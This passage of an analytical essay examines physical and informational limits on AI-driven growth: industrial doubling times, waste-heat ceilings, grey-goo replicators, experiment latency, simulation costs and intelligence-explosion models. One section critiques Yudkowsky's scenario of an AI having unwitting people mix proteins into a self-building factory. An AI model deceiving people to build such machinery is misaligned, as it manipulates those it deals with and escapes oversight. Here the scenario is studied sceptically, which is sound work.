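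Today's economy grows much more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building extra factories would also be pointless without workers to staff them. Binder calculated that an automated economy would still double every 20 months if it reinvested only half its output. If it gave up fossil fuels, its doubling time would be closer to two years than one, even with full reinvestment.

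Construction delays matter more in a fast-growing economy, because materials tied up in an unfinished factory could have been producing more machines. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* assumes that robot crews working day and night could build a factory in three to six months, compared with one to two years for most factories now. Even with construction delays included, he found a doubling time well under two years.

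This growth rate applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy has few robots and too few of the machine tools needed to make them. Binder expected total output to take several years to double after AI became capable enough, and electricity generation to take about four years to double the first time and two years the second.

Several readers thought advanced chips would hold growth back. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, so the economy could compensate for long delays by building more chip plants. But he conceded that his broad industrial categories could hide a shortage. For example, records of total machinery spending would not show a shortage of reducers, which are one type of gearbox.

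A commenter who shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, thought the work showed that an industrial explosion was possible but gave very little indication of how likely it was. That seems fair, because the calculation gives good reason to think that present methods of production could support yearly doubling without human labour, but it doesn't show whether AI will replace all that labour or whether governments would let the growth happen.

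### How quickly could a power supply copy itself?

Every machine takes energy to build, so an economy cannot grow faster than its power supply. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules per day, it needs ten days to generate the energy used to make it. Even if all its output went into making more panels, the number of panels could grow by at most 10% per day, doubling about every seven days.

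Today's solar installations take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, largely because manufacturers build them to last for decades. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, Binder considered plastic-film panels that weigh 100 grams per square metre and are designed to last one year. With batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line, such a system would take about ten days to generate the energy used to make it. Including the factories that make it and production delays raises the doubling time to 16 days. Other versions of the design had doubling times of between about ten days and a month.

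Nobody has built this system. It relies on a type of solar cell that manufacturers do not yet make at scale, and on a battery catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours. Binder also worked out much of the design with help from an AI model. Robots and chips have longer supply chains than panels and wires, so they could easily take longer to double. Still, the result suggests that the yearly doubling in his other work reflects present technology rather than a physical limit.

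Davidson and Hadshar treated biology as a guide to the fastest doubling time that machines could achieve. One reader objected that evolution need not have found the shortest possible doubling time, so machines might beat it. But algae cannot generate electricity or hold up a bridge. Their two-hour doubling time shows that something as simple as algae can copy itself quickly, and is much weaker evidence of how fast an industry that makes steel and computers could double.

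### Molecular manufacturing

Drexler proposed molecular manufacturing, in which machines would build objects by positioning reactive molecules. By the scaling rule, machines small enough to do this could work extremely fast. He calculated that a full manufacturing system could produce its own mass in about 1,000 seconds. Freitas considered a simpler device of about 70 million atoms, with two of Drexler's arms, designed only to copy itself. The arms would take 35 seconds to place the atoms one at a time, and he estimated that a complete copy would take at least 100 seconds. Moving the arms a hundred times faster might reduce this to one second, but he thought the extra heat and errors probably ruled that out.

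The best-known objections came from Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. He argued that a chemical reaction depends on all the atoms around the one being moved, and that to control them all, a machine would need more tiny fingers than could fit in a space a few atoms wide. He also argued that the atom would stick to the finger that carried it. Drexler answered that his designs had no such fingers. They would bring reactive molecules together in the right position, as enzymes and ribosomes (the parts of a cell that build proteins) do. Smalley replied that enzymes work in water, where they cannot make materials such as steel or crystals of silicon.

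Ribosomes show that molecular machines can assemble complicated products from instructions, but a bacterial ribosome adds only about 20 amino acids per second, while Drexler's arm would make a million placements per second. Some enzymes process a million molecules per second, but each performs a single reaction. The US National Research Council concluded in a 2006 review that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of the manufacturing systems Drexler had in mind. His doubling times are best treated as design calculations for machines that may be impossible to build.

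### Heat and runaway replicators

Freitas assumed such machines would work and asked how quickly they could turn all living matter into copies of themselves, a scenario often called "grey goo". With simple exponential growth, one device with a copying time of 100 seconds and its copies would consume the biosphere in about two hours. He then worked out what would slow this growth.

Devices carried by the wind at 10 metres per second would take nearly a month to spread around the world from a single place, but releasing them at a million sites would cut this to 40 minutes. Shortages of particular elements could also slow them. Some of Drexler's designs contain so much sulphur that collecting it from living things might make each copy take up to 41 times longer to build.

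Heat is a much harder limit to avoid. Drexler estimated that molecular manufacturing would release about 100 megajoules for each kilogram it produced, unless engineers designed it to save energy. The world contains about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of living matter, so converting it all would release around 5 × 10²³ joules. The planet can lose that heat only by radiating it into space. A warmer surface radiates faster, so the time depends on how much warming the devices can tolerate. Freitas calculated that the process would take about 20 months if the devices kept the warming to 4°C. Even if they let the surface reach the boiling point of water, the last doubling would take around 12 days.

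If devices copied themselves every 100 seconds but kept the Earth's average surface temperature below 27°C, heat would start to limit them when they had consumed only 0.001% of the biosphere. Consuming the rest would take 17 more doublings, which would last seven months instead of less than half an hour. Freitas concluded that people would have time to notice and respond, because faster replicators would produce more heat and be easier to detect.

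The result depends heavily on the 100-megajoule figure. Drexler thought that nearly reversible methods might reduce it to 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, and the last doubling could then take about 1,000 seconds without boiling the oceans. Freitas knew of no design that could achieve this, but there may be no general law that forbids it. In 2013 the physicist Jeremy England derived a bound that many people read as linking the growth rate of any self-copying system to the energy it wastes. *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates* (2024) argues that no such universal link can exist, so the minimum heat has to be worked out separately for each design.

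### How many doublings does the Earth allow?

The same heat balance applies to ordinary industry. People use about 20 trillion watts of power, nearly all of which ends up as heat. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight, 6,000 times as much. Thirteen doublings of human energy use would therefore exceed the sunlight the planet absorbs.

Warming would become severe sooner. The Earth must radiate as much energy as it receives, and the power it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. So if waste heat adds a fraction f to the absorbed sunlight, the temperature is multiplied by (1 + f)^(1/4). The Earth radiates to space like an object at 255 kelvin, and the table assumes that the ground warms by the same number of degrees as this radiating temperature.

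| Doublings from now | Energy use (trillion watts) | Compared with absorbed sunlight | Warming from waste heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.02% | 0.01°C |
| 6 | 1,300 | 1% | 0.7°C |
| 8 | 5,100 | 4% | 2.6°C |
| 10 | 20,000 | 17% | 10°C |
| 12 | 82,000 | 67% | 35°C |

The real warming would probably be greater, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat. Eight doublings would be dangerous, and ten would be catastrophic for most life. An economy that doubled every year would reach that point in about a decade, and one that doubled every two weeks would take less than five months.

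Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* describes a similar limit calculated by the physicist Tom Murphy. He assumed that energy use grows 2.3% per year, which doubles it about every thirty years. At that rate, waste heat would bring Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in roughly 400 years. If energy use doubled every year, this would take 13 or 14 years.

Solar power on the ground largely avoids the heat problem, because the Earth would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway, but the supply of sunlight then becomes the limit. The 3,000-fold increase that Davidson and colleagues expected from solar power on Earth allows between 11 and 12 doublings, but it would require turning about half of all the sunlight the Earth absorbs into useful energy. Binder's thin panels would produce about 6,000 trillion watts if they covered all the land on Earth, which is 300 times present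 energy use and only about eight doublings. Eight seems more realistic, but even that would leave no room for farms or forests.

An industry that started with one tonne of machines would therefore match the mass of everything people have built after about forty doublings. It could then double only about eight to ten more times on Earth if it used as much energy per tonne as industry does now. Collecting all of the Sun's output would allow about thirty further doublings, but most of the machines would have to be in space.

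## Must an optimizer wait for experiments?

An optimizer has to wait for an experiment whenever its goal depends on a fact that nobody has measured and that it cannot calculate. In January 2020, Moderna settled the design of its covid-19 vaccine two days after scientists in China published the virus's genetic sequence. Testing the vaccine, manufacturing it and getting it authorized in the United States took another eleven months. Infinitely fast designers would have saved only the two days. Better designers might have saved more by needing fewer or shorter tests, and much of the disagreement about AI and science is about how much time this could save.

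### The case that experiments limit the pace

In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) argues that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would have to wait as people do for cells to divide, mice to age and metals to corrode. Luuk uses drug development as an example. By one estimate, about 10³³ molecules have the general properties of a drug. After chemists pick a promising one, making it takes days to weeks, testing it for toxicity takes weeks to months, and trials in patients take years. Most candidates fail, and researchers often need one result before they can design the next test.

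Luuk built a computer model of research to estimate how much intelligence helps. It contains 100 hypotheses that may be useful and up to 900 that are worthless. Some of the useful ones become testable only after others have passed. An agent tests one hypothesis at a time. It picks the best one available with probability β and otherwise picks at random, so β represents the agent's intelligence. Every test takes the same amount of time, regardless of β.

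If a fraction r of the available hypotheses would pass a test, the chance that the agent's next pick succeeds is

β + (1 − β)r

If r is 1/20, Luuk's "regular" agent (β = 0.1) succeeds 14.5% of the time and the superintelligent one (β = 0.9) succeeds 90.5%, so the superintelligent agent makes discoveries about six times as fast. This ratio rises as useful hypotheses become rarer, but it cannot exceed 0.9/0.1, or 9.

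The table shows how many tests each agent needed in Luuk's model of a physical science, where nine in ten hypotheses were worthless. The last column is based on one month per test.

| Agent | β | Tests until the last useful discovery | Time at a month per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.0009 | 806 | 67 years |
| Naive | 0.009 | 543 | 45 years |
| Regular | 0.1 | 88 | 7 years |
| Superintelligent | 0.9 | 9.8 | 10 months |
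| Perfect | 1 | 9.0 | 9 months |

The superintelligent agent makes seven years of progress in ten months, but perfect judgement would save it less than another month. In a similar model of a digital field, it needs about ten tests, so it would finish in about ten minutes if each test took a minute.

The ninefold ceiling is weaker than it looks because it depends on giving the regular agent a β of 0.1, which Luuk chose rather than measured. If people pick the best hypothesis only once in a thousand attempts, the ceiling rises to 900-fold. The minimum of about nine tests is the more interesting result, because no increase in β can remove it. But it also depends on the model's restrictions, since the agent cannot run tests side by side, settle several hypotheses with one test, learn anything without testing, or find a quicker test. Luuk describes the fixed duration of tests as the model's strongest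 assumption and does not claim that the model represents real AI systems.

### A century of biology in ten years?

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. His main prediction, quoted in *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024), is that AI will let biologists make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, roughly a tenfold speed-up. According to Shimabukuro (2026), a commentary written with help from ChatGPT, Amodei allowed for delays from animal experiments, hardware design and clinical trials.

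Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop and six of those are clinical trials. By Amdahl's law, even infinitely fast thinking would make development only 1.7 times as fast. Amodei's estimate therefore requires shorter trials, or a lot of progress that does not have to wait for them.

Clinical trials could plausibly be shorter if AI finds better drugs. The number of patients needed to detect an effect falls with the square of the effect's size, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many patients. Recruiting patients often takes much of a trial's time. But a larger effect does not shorten the wait if doctors want to know whether a drug is still safe after five years.

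According to *From Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei also wrote that he was open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years in one. These views are consistent if the main obstacle is the delay at the start, even though 1,000 years in ten averages 100 years per year. Few long experiments would have time to finish in the first year. Later, many would be finishing at once, and researchers could use better instruments and methods developed from the early results.

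Amodei's estimate starts when "powerful AI" arrives. In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he says that could be one or two years away, or considerably further. He imagines 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing around 2027. That would be several times as many researchers as the world has now, but at first they would have to share the existing laboratories.

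### Running many tests at once

Suppose a chemist wants to find which of 2²⁰ (about a million) acid strengths is the strongest that a new coating can survive for a week. The coating survives every acid weaker than some threshold and fails in every stronger one. Each test of the middle remaining strength rules out half the range, so at one test per week the chemist needs 20 weeks.

If the chemist spaces k samples evenly across the range, one round shows which of k + 1 parts contains the threshold. After R rounds, the chemist can distinguish (k + 1)ᴿ strengths. With 101 samples per round, three rounds are enough, because 102³ is slightly more than 2²⁰.

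| Samples tested per round | Rounds | Total samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 10 | 30 |
| 31 | 4 | 124 |
| 101 | 3 | 303 |
| 1,023 | 2 | 2,046 |
| 1,048,575 | 1 | 1,048,575 |

Cutting the search from 20 weeks to 3 takes about 15 times as many samples, and cutting it from 2 weeks to 1 takes another 500-fold increase. Enlarging the laboratory therefore soon saves little additional time.

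Parallel testing cannot speed up some processes, such as inbreeding mice. Geneticists call a strain of mice inbred after 20 generations of mating brothers with sisters. A generation takes about ten weeks, so this takes nearly four years. A breeder with a thousand cages could produce many inbred strains in that time, but could not produce the first one any sooner, because each generation must be born before it can produce the next.

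Many research projects lie between these cases, because each result affects what to test next but does not supply the material for it. An optimizer can then run possible follow-up experiments before it knows which one it will need. If each experiment has ten possible results, and each result calls for a different next experiment, the optimizer could run the first experiment, all ten possible second ones and all hundred possible third ones together. Running 111 experiments at a time, it would complete three rounds in the time of one, and 20 rounds in the time of seven. Completing all 20 rounds at once would take about 10¹⁹ experiments.

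Luuk accepts that parallel tests raise throughput but argues that they often cannot reduce the latency of the most important tests. The mouse-breeding example supports this. But the argument does not show that most important discoveries require a similar wait, and even breeders can sometimes shorten it. Plant breeders can grow a plant from a single pollen grain and double its chromosomes, which gives a completely inbred line in one or two generations.

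### Laboratories that run themselves

Automated laboratories, in which software chooses the experiments and machines carry them out, give some evidence of how much time these methods save. In 2025, Milad Abolhasani's group at North Carolina State University described one that makes quantum dots, tiny crystals used in screens and lights. Pumps push the ingredients through a narrow tube where they react. Earlier automated laboratories waited for each reaction to settle before measuring it, which could take up to an hour. The new one keeps changing the mixture and measures it every half second as it flows past. The group reported that the new laboratory produced at least ten times as much data in the same time.

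In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had connected the AI model GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory and let it design reaction mixtures for making proteins outside living cells. The system tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds, and the companies said that the best one cut the cost of producing protein by 40%. The method suits this problem because thousands of small reactions can run side by side and finish within hours. A laboratory that tests drugs in mice could automate the same decisions and still wait months for results.

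A laboratory that runs experiments quickly can still get the results wrong. In 2023, the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that its robots, working continuously, had made 41 new materials in 17 days. The chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop and their colleagues concluded that none of the materials was new. The software's analysis of what the robots had made was unreliable. Checking results like these may take longer than producing them.

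### Getting more from each test

Yudkowsky's *Einstein's Arrogance* notes that picking one hypothesis out of 100 million takes about 27 bits of evidence. With one yes-or-no test per month, each providing one bit, collecting that evidence would take 27 months. If each test instead had 1,000 equally likely results that an instrument could tell apart, it would provide about 10 bits, and three months might be enough.

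Some experiments already test many possibilities at once. Biologists can switch off a different gene in each cell of a single batch, covering nearly every human gene, about 20,000 in all. After a few weeks, they sequence the survivors' DNA to find out which genes the cells needed. The experiment still has to last as long as the cells take to grow or die.

Luuk considers this reply and expects richer results to reduce the number of tests by a constant factor. He says his results already allow for this, because the perfect agent wastes almost no tests. That doesn't seem right, because the perfect agent needs about nine tests only if each one can confirm just one hypothesis. If a single test could confirm three, the minimum would fall to about three. Luuk's better argument is that someone has to develop and check a new instrument before relying on it, which itself takes experiments. He concedes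 that once the instrument works, later tests could be much faster, and that his model leaves this out.

A detailed measurement is useful only if the competing hypotheses predict different results for it. For example, filming a patient in great detail would not show whether a pill will prevent a heart attack ten years later.

### How much can thought extract from old data?

In Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message*, people live in a world where the average IQ is 140. Stars begin to brighten and dim, one every second, in a pattern that encodes a picture. The picture contains 4.2 million bits and takes about six weeks to arrive. Another follows every ten years. After three pictures, physicists have a good theory of the aliens' universe, which has different dimensions from ours, while hardly any time has passed for the aliens sending the pictures.

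Yudkowsky uses the story to argue that people extract very little of the information in their observations. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, but not that it would be sure of the theory. Near the Earth's surface, relativistic effects are smaller than one part in a billion, far too small for a webcam to detect. Three frames could suggest the theory to a very good mathematician, but deciding between Newton's theory and Einstein's would take better measurements.

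Each additional bit of data can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining probability, so 4.2 million bits could in principle distinguish 2⁴²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ hypotheses. In practice, two other limits on learning from data matter more. Checking every hypothesis would take an impossible amount of computing, as with any blind search. And, as Yudkowsky himself says, an optimizer cannot learn about a quantity from data that have no connection with it. In *Bandgaps, Brains, and Bioweapons*, titotal gives the example of an AI that tries to guess the name of someone's first cat from a week of conversation. If a stranger named the cat twenty years ago, the conversation probably contains almost no information about the name, and a better mind could not recover it.

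Yudkowsky's best real example is Einstein, who, according to *Einstein's Speed*, developed general relativity almost without new data. He noticed that the mass that resists a push always equals the mass that gravity pulls on, and he expected a new law to have the same character as the laws physicists already knew. He used an unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit only to check the answer. Yudkowsky argues that a less insightful civilization might have needed decades of extra measurements to reach the same theory.

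Luuk answers that such a theory becomes knowledge only when an experiment confirms it. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but did not detect it until 2012. Luuk also argues that Archimedes could not have discovered relativity, however clever he was, because he lacked the mathematics and the measurements that led to it.

An optimizer needs experiments to know that a theory is true, but it may not need to know this before acting. If it is 90% sure that a design will work, it can build it straight away. If the design works, the optimizer has tested it and finished the project at the same time. This makes sense when a failure would waste little time or money, as with a cheap chemical reaction, but much less sense for a ten-year construction project.

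Einstein's example is also less encouraging for biology than for physics. A few simple laws govern gravity everywhere, so knowing some laws helped him guess another. Living cells contain thousands of parts that evolution changed piece by piece, and many of their details could easily have been different. Yudkowsky cautions that we remember the people who guessed right from little evidence and forget most of those who guessed wrong. He recommends relying on pure thought only when experiments are too expensive or dangerous.

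### Choosing goals with quick feedback

An optimizer with several ways to reach its goal can favour the ones it can test quickly. For example, a biologist can study a basic process in fast-dividing bacteria instead of in mice. Software tests, mathematical proofs and experiments on AI models need no laboratory. Luuk agrees that his argument is weakest in digital fields, where trial and error can be fast and run in parallel.

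Medicine can sometimes use an early sign in place of a slow outcome. Trials of HIV drugs measure the amount of virus in the blood, which changes within weeks, so doctors do not have to wait for patients to fall ill. But early signs can mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting this to prevent deaths. When researchers ran a large trial, patients on two of the drugs died more than twice as often as those on a placebo. Researchers had to observe the slow outcome at least once to learn whether the early sign was a good guide to it.

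Quick feedback therefore helps most when an optimizer can choose its goal. Someone trying to make money can pick a business that gives results quickly, but there is much less choice in how to find out whether a treatment extends human life to 120.

### Can simulation replace experiment?

If a computer could calculate exactly what matter will do, an optimizer could simulate its experiments instead of running them. Physicists know the laws of ordinary atoms very well, but applying them exactly takes too much computing.

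An exact description of n particles, each with two possible states, generally needs 2ⁿ numbers, because quantum mechanics assigns an amplitude to every combination of states. Fifty particles need about 10¹⁵ numbers, and three hundred need 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the 10⁹⁰ bits Lloyd estimated for the whole observable universe.

Electrons in a crystal are harder still, because each can be in many places. titotal, a computational physicist, describes a simplified calculation for table salt. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom have 28 electrons in total. If each electron can be at any point on a 10 by 10 by 10 grid, describing them takes 1,000²⁸, or 10⁸⁴, numbers.

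A quantum computer could avoid part of this problem. It would represent 300 two-state particles with 300 qubits and might calculate some of their properties efficiently. But physicists expect quantum computers to speed up only certain calculations, and even a calculation that is efficient in theory can take too long in practice.

Scientists therefore use approximations. titotal's main example is calculating the band gap, a range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have. It determines the colour of an LED and how well a solar cell absorbs light. A fast method called LDA treats the electrons roughly as though they were in a uniform cloud, and its running time grows with the cube of the number of electrons. A more accurate method called GW takes time proportional to the fourth power of that number. The table gives titotal's illustration for a supercomputer with 128 processor cores.

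| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1.7 hours |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
| 10,000 | 1.9 years | 19,000 years |

LDA often gets the band gap wrong by a factor of two. In the results that titotal cites, the best version of GW was still off by 7% for calcium oxide, 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. Neither method was guaranteed to give an answer within 1%.

The time a GW calculation takes grows with the fourth power of the number of electrons, so a computer 10,000 times faster can handle only ten times as many electrons in the same time, and its answers are no more accurate. A better approximation could help much more, but titotal argues that nobody can assume one exists, since there may be a mathematical limit on how accurately any method can solve these problems in a reasonable time.

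Even a perfect simulation method would need an accurate description of the object it was simulating. A real piece of silicon contains impurities and defects that affect its behaviour, and someone has to measure them.

titotal applies this criticism to a scenario in which Yudkowsky imagines an AI designing proteins that assemble into a tiny factory. People mix the proteins without knowing what they are for, and the factory builds more advanced machines. For this to work almost immediately, the AI would have to predict how entirely new proteins behave together, how the factory they form behaves, and how its products behave in turn. Each prediction would rely on the one before, so errors would build up. titotal put the chance that at least one step of the full plan would need extensive experiments at over 99%. The AI would then have to set up a laboratory and work through failures, which could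 turn a plan of days or weeks into a much longer one.

The 99% figure is a personal estimate about one plan, and titotal says that a different plan might be easier. The comparison with band gaps is also imperfect, because guaranteeing 1% accuracy for any material is harder than designing something that works. A designer can choose materials and shapes whose behaviour is easy to predict. Engineers build bridges from standard beams and add a margin of safety instead of calculating the position of every atom. The question for new technology is whether any useful design is simple enough to predict, and nobody knows the answer for molecular machines.

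AlphaFold, a neural network from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids without exactly simulating every electron. In a 2020 competition, many of its predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements, which can take months or years for a single protein. It learned from over 100,000 protein structures that researchers had measured over about fifty years, along with the sequences of many related proteins.

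AlphaFold therefore relied on experiments that people had already done. Similar methods should work wherever people have collected a lot of relevant data, but they are less reliable for substances unlike any in that data. titotal notes that researchers mostly use AlphaFold alongside experiments, to decide which ones are worth doing. A chemist might screen a thousand candidates with a rough calculation, check the best hundred with a more accurate one, and make only the few that still look promising. If laboratory tests had taken most of the time, this could save far more time than running each test faster.

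### Why better measurements buy little extra forecast

In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, use a simple example called the logistic map. Start with a number x between 0 and 1, replace it with rx(1 − x), where r is a constant, and repeat. For some values of r the sequence is chaotic, and an initial uncertainty ε grows on average by a factor of 2^λ at each step, where λ measures how chaotic the system is. After n steps, the uncertainty is about

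ε × 2^(λn)

A forecast becomes useless when this reaches some tolerance δ. Solving for n gives

useful steps = log₂(δ/ε) / λ

If the first measurement is made a thousand times more accurate, the error takes log₂(1,000)/λ, or about 10/λ, more steps to fill the whole range, however accurate the measurement already was. With r = 4, λ is 1, so an initial error of one in a million fills the range after about 20 steps, one in a billion after about 30, and one in a trillion after about 40.

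If errors in a weather forecast doubled every day, each thousandfold improvement in every measuring instrument would extend the forecast by ten days. The gain is probably smaller in the real atmosphere, because small disturbances grow faster than large ones. A superintelligence could predict the weather better than people can, but it could not forecast a particular storm a year ahead by thinking harder about today's data.

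This limits long plans that depend on exact predictions, but it matters less if the optimizer can keep observing and correcting. A person balancing a broom on one hand cannot predict which way it will lean in a minute, but can easily respond to how it is leaning now.

### How many bits does control take?

Touchette and Lloyd found a limit on how much observation can help. They measure disorder by entropy, counted in bits. A controller can reduce entropy without looking, for example by resetting every switch in a building to "off". If it looks first, it can choose its action to suit what it sees. Let I be the information, in bits, that its observations provide about the system. Then

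entropy removed with observation ≤ most entropy removable without observation + I

Before the controller acts, someone who knows its observation is on average I bits less uncertain about the system than someone who does not. The controller then takes one fixed action for each observation. No fixed action can remove more entropy than the best blind one, so the person who knows the observation is left with at least the original entropy, minus I, minus the most a blind action can remove. Someone who does not know the observation is at least as uncertain, which proves the bound.

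Suppose a switch is equally likely to be on or off, and the controller can either flip it or leave it alone. If the controller acts without checking the switch, it removes no entropy, because the switch is still equally likely to be on or off. If it checks first, it gains one bit of information and can make sure the switch ends up off, which removes one bit of entropy.

The same reasoning applies to chaos. To keep a chaotic system within a fixed range using small adjustments that do not remove the chaos, a controller has to gain at least λ bits of information per step, where λ is the number of times errors double per step. If errors double every second, this is only one bit per second, which even a cheap sensor can supply. Delay is more likely to be the problem. If an adjustment takes ten seconds to have an effect, the error will have grown about a thousandfold by then. A faster computer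 shortens only the part of the delay spent computing.

The bound limits the removal of disorder, which is different from achieving a goal. A controller that turns off every light in a city removes as much entropy as one that turns them all on, even if the goal was to light the streets. John Wentworth, who studies the theory of agents, conjectured that a similar limit applies to optimization itself, with each extra bit a system observes letting it perform at most one extra bit of optimization. He measured optimization by how much information the outcome gives about a randomly assigned goal, so a system that can reliably produce any of 2ᵏ outcomes on request performs k bits.

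The conjecture is false. Suppose a random 50-bit password protects a machine that can set a million switches in any pattern. Without the password, the optimizer has one chance in 2⁵⁰ of guessing it, so its expected optimization is about a billionth of a bit. Once it observes the 50 bits of the password, it can perform a million bits of optimization.

This does not contradict Touchette and Lloyd. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, their longer paper, explains that the blind maximum is the most entropy a blind controller could remove across all starting situations. One such situation is a machine whose password happens to be the one the controller always enters, so the blind maximum already includes the million bits.

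Scientific discoveries can resemble the password. In the early twentieth century, the company BASF needed a cheap catalyst for making ammonia, the basis of most artificial fertilizer. Its chemists tested thousands of mixtures before settling on one made mainly of iron. Picking one mixture out of 4,000 takes only 12 bits of information, but that choice made it possible to produce fertilizer on a huge scale. An optimizer in the same position would need very little information from the world, and the time it took would depend on how many mixtures it had to test and how many it could test at once.

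## How fast can AI systems improve their successors?

If a developer needs three months to build each new AI system, it can complete only four rounds of improvement in a year, however good its systems are at AI research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) calls the time for one round the generation time. Systems that are better at research can shorten the thinking in each round, but a round also takes experiments, training runs and sometimes new chips.

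### Solomonoff's and Moravec's models

In the speed explosion that Chalmers traced to Solomonoff, the doublings take 2 years, 1 year, half a year and so on, so speed becomes infinite after 4 years. Solomonoff's own equations instead describe a research community that grows by buying artificial researchers. Let c be the size of the community and x the computing power that a dollar buys, both starting at 1, and let R be the rate of spending. Then

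dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

In the first equation, spending adds researchers. In the second, a larger community makes computing cheaper at a faster rate. Solomonoff set A to 0.173, so that a community of constant size would double x every four years. Differentiating the first equation and putting in the second gives d²c/dt² = Ac × dc/dt, which integrates to

dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2

Growth rises with the square of the community's size, so c reaches infinity at a finite date. Solomonoff calculated that this would take 4.6 years for R = 1, 11.1 years for R = 0.1 and 21.5 years for R = 0.01. Cutting the spending a hundredfold therefore makes the wait less than five times as long. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down before then, but still thought the community could grow a hundredfold in about 11 years.

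*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, by the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999), models how growth depends on the strength of the feedback between knowledge and computing power. In the model, computers add to the world's knowledge at a rate that depends on their total power. If that power is proportional to knowledge, both grow exponentially. If it is proportional to the square of knowledge, both reach infinity at a finite date. The square could arise if doubling knowledge doubled both the speed of each computer and the number of computers.

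Moravec had started with the stronger assumption that each new idea multiplies computing speed, but admitted it was too optimistic because new ideas often make old ones obsolete. Hal Finney, in a message quoted in Hanson's *Re: Hans Moravec* (1999), objected that returns would diminish and that coordinating more and more computers and people would waste effort.

Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, came closer to the threshold. The equation dx/dt = x^(1+1/n), with x starting at 1, reaches infinity at t = n, so even very slightly more than proportional feedback is eventually enough. But he also found an exception:

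dx/dt = x(1 + ln x), which gives x = e^(eᵗ − 1)

This grows faster than any exponential but stays finite at every date. At t = 3 it reaches about 190 million, while ordinary exponential growth would reach 20.

The same threshold applies to successive generations of machines. If the first generation takes two years and generation n works n² times as fast, the generations take 2 years, 6 months, 2.7 months and so on, for a total of about 3.3 years. If generation n works only n times as fast, the first million generations take about 29 years, and the total grows without limit.

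### When can progress reach infinity?

These differential equations treat improvement as continuous, as though every small gain immediately helped to produce the next. Ord argues that this makes an infinity look too easy to reach, because real AI systems improve in rounds. Let Tₙ be the duration of round n and ΔAₙ the capability it adds. His theorem is that capability reaches infinity by a finite date if and only if

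ΣTₙ is finite and ΣΔAₙ is infinite

If the durations of successive rounds of improvement add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date, so the total gain by then is finite. If the gains add up to a finite total, capability can never rise by more than that total. If instead the durations have a finite sum and the gains add up to infinity, infinitely many rounds finish by a finite date, and capability passes every level by then.

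Large gains per round cannot make up for rounds that shorten too slowly. Suppose round n takes 1/n years and multiplies capability A by 2ᴬ. Starting from 1, capability grows to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a 620-digit number, but it never reaches infinity because the rounds' durations add up to infinity. Now suppose round n takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to capability. Capability then reaches infinity after about 100 years.

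Ord does not expect a real system to reach infinity. The theorem matters because it distinguishes growth that reaches infinity in finite time from growth that outpaces every exponential but stays finite at every date. Economists' models often treat the two as one. The second kind can occur if the gains grow fast enough but the generation time has a minimum, and Ord considers it much more likely.

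Some measures of capability can reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. If a system's error rate falls to zero on some set of tasks, the average time between its errors on those tasks becomes infinite, though it may be unable to do anything else. Ord gives a similar warning about the time horizon, a measure from the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) based on how long a task takes a skilled person. An infinite time horizon would show perfect reliability on tasks like those in the test, which is much less than unlimited intelligence.

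### What a minimum generation time does

Suppose the first doubling of capability takes 24 months and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, but none can take less than a month. The first five doublings take 46.5 months, and the sixth finishes at month 47.5. At month 48, when capability would become infinite without the minimum, it is 64 times its starting level. It continues to double every month.

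| Shortest possible doubling | Capability at month 48 | Capability at month 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 8 | 16 |
| 6 months | 16 | 64 |
| 3 months | 32 | 512 |
| 1 month | 64 | 262,144 |
| 1 week | 256 | about 10¹⁸ |

The minimum makes a modest difference by month 48 and a very large one a year later. An observer who saw only the first three doublings, at months 24, 36 and 42, could not tell which of the last four rows applied.

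Ord describes how an explosion might unfold if each round multiplies capability by a constant factor. Capability first grows exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, the rounds get shorter and growth speeds up. Once the rounds cannot get shorter, growth is exponential again, but much faster than at first. It then slows as capability approaches some ceiling. If each doubling took a month, the 13 orders of magnitude of software improvement that Forethought estimated would take about three and a half years.

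A one-time increase in speed could still be dangerous. If AI made research ten times faster and the pace then stayed constant, each year would bring a decade of progress. Ord thinks this could be too fast for companies and governments to manage.

### What sets the minimum today?

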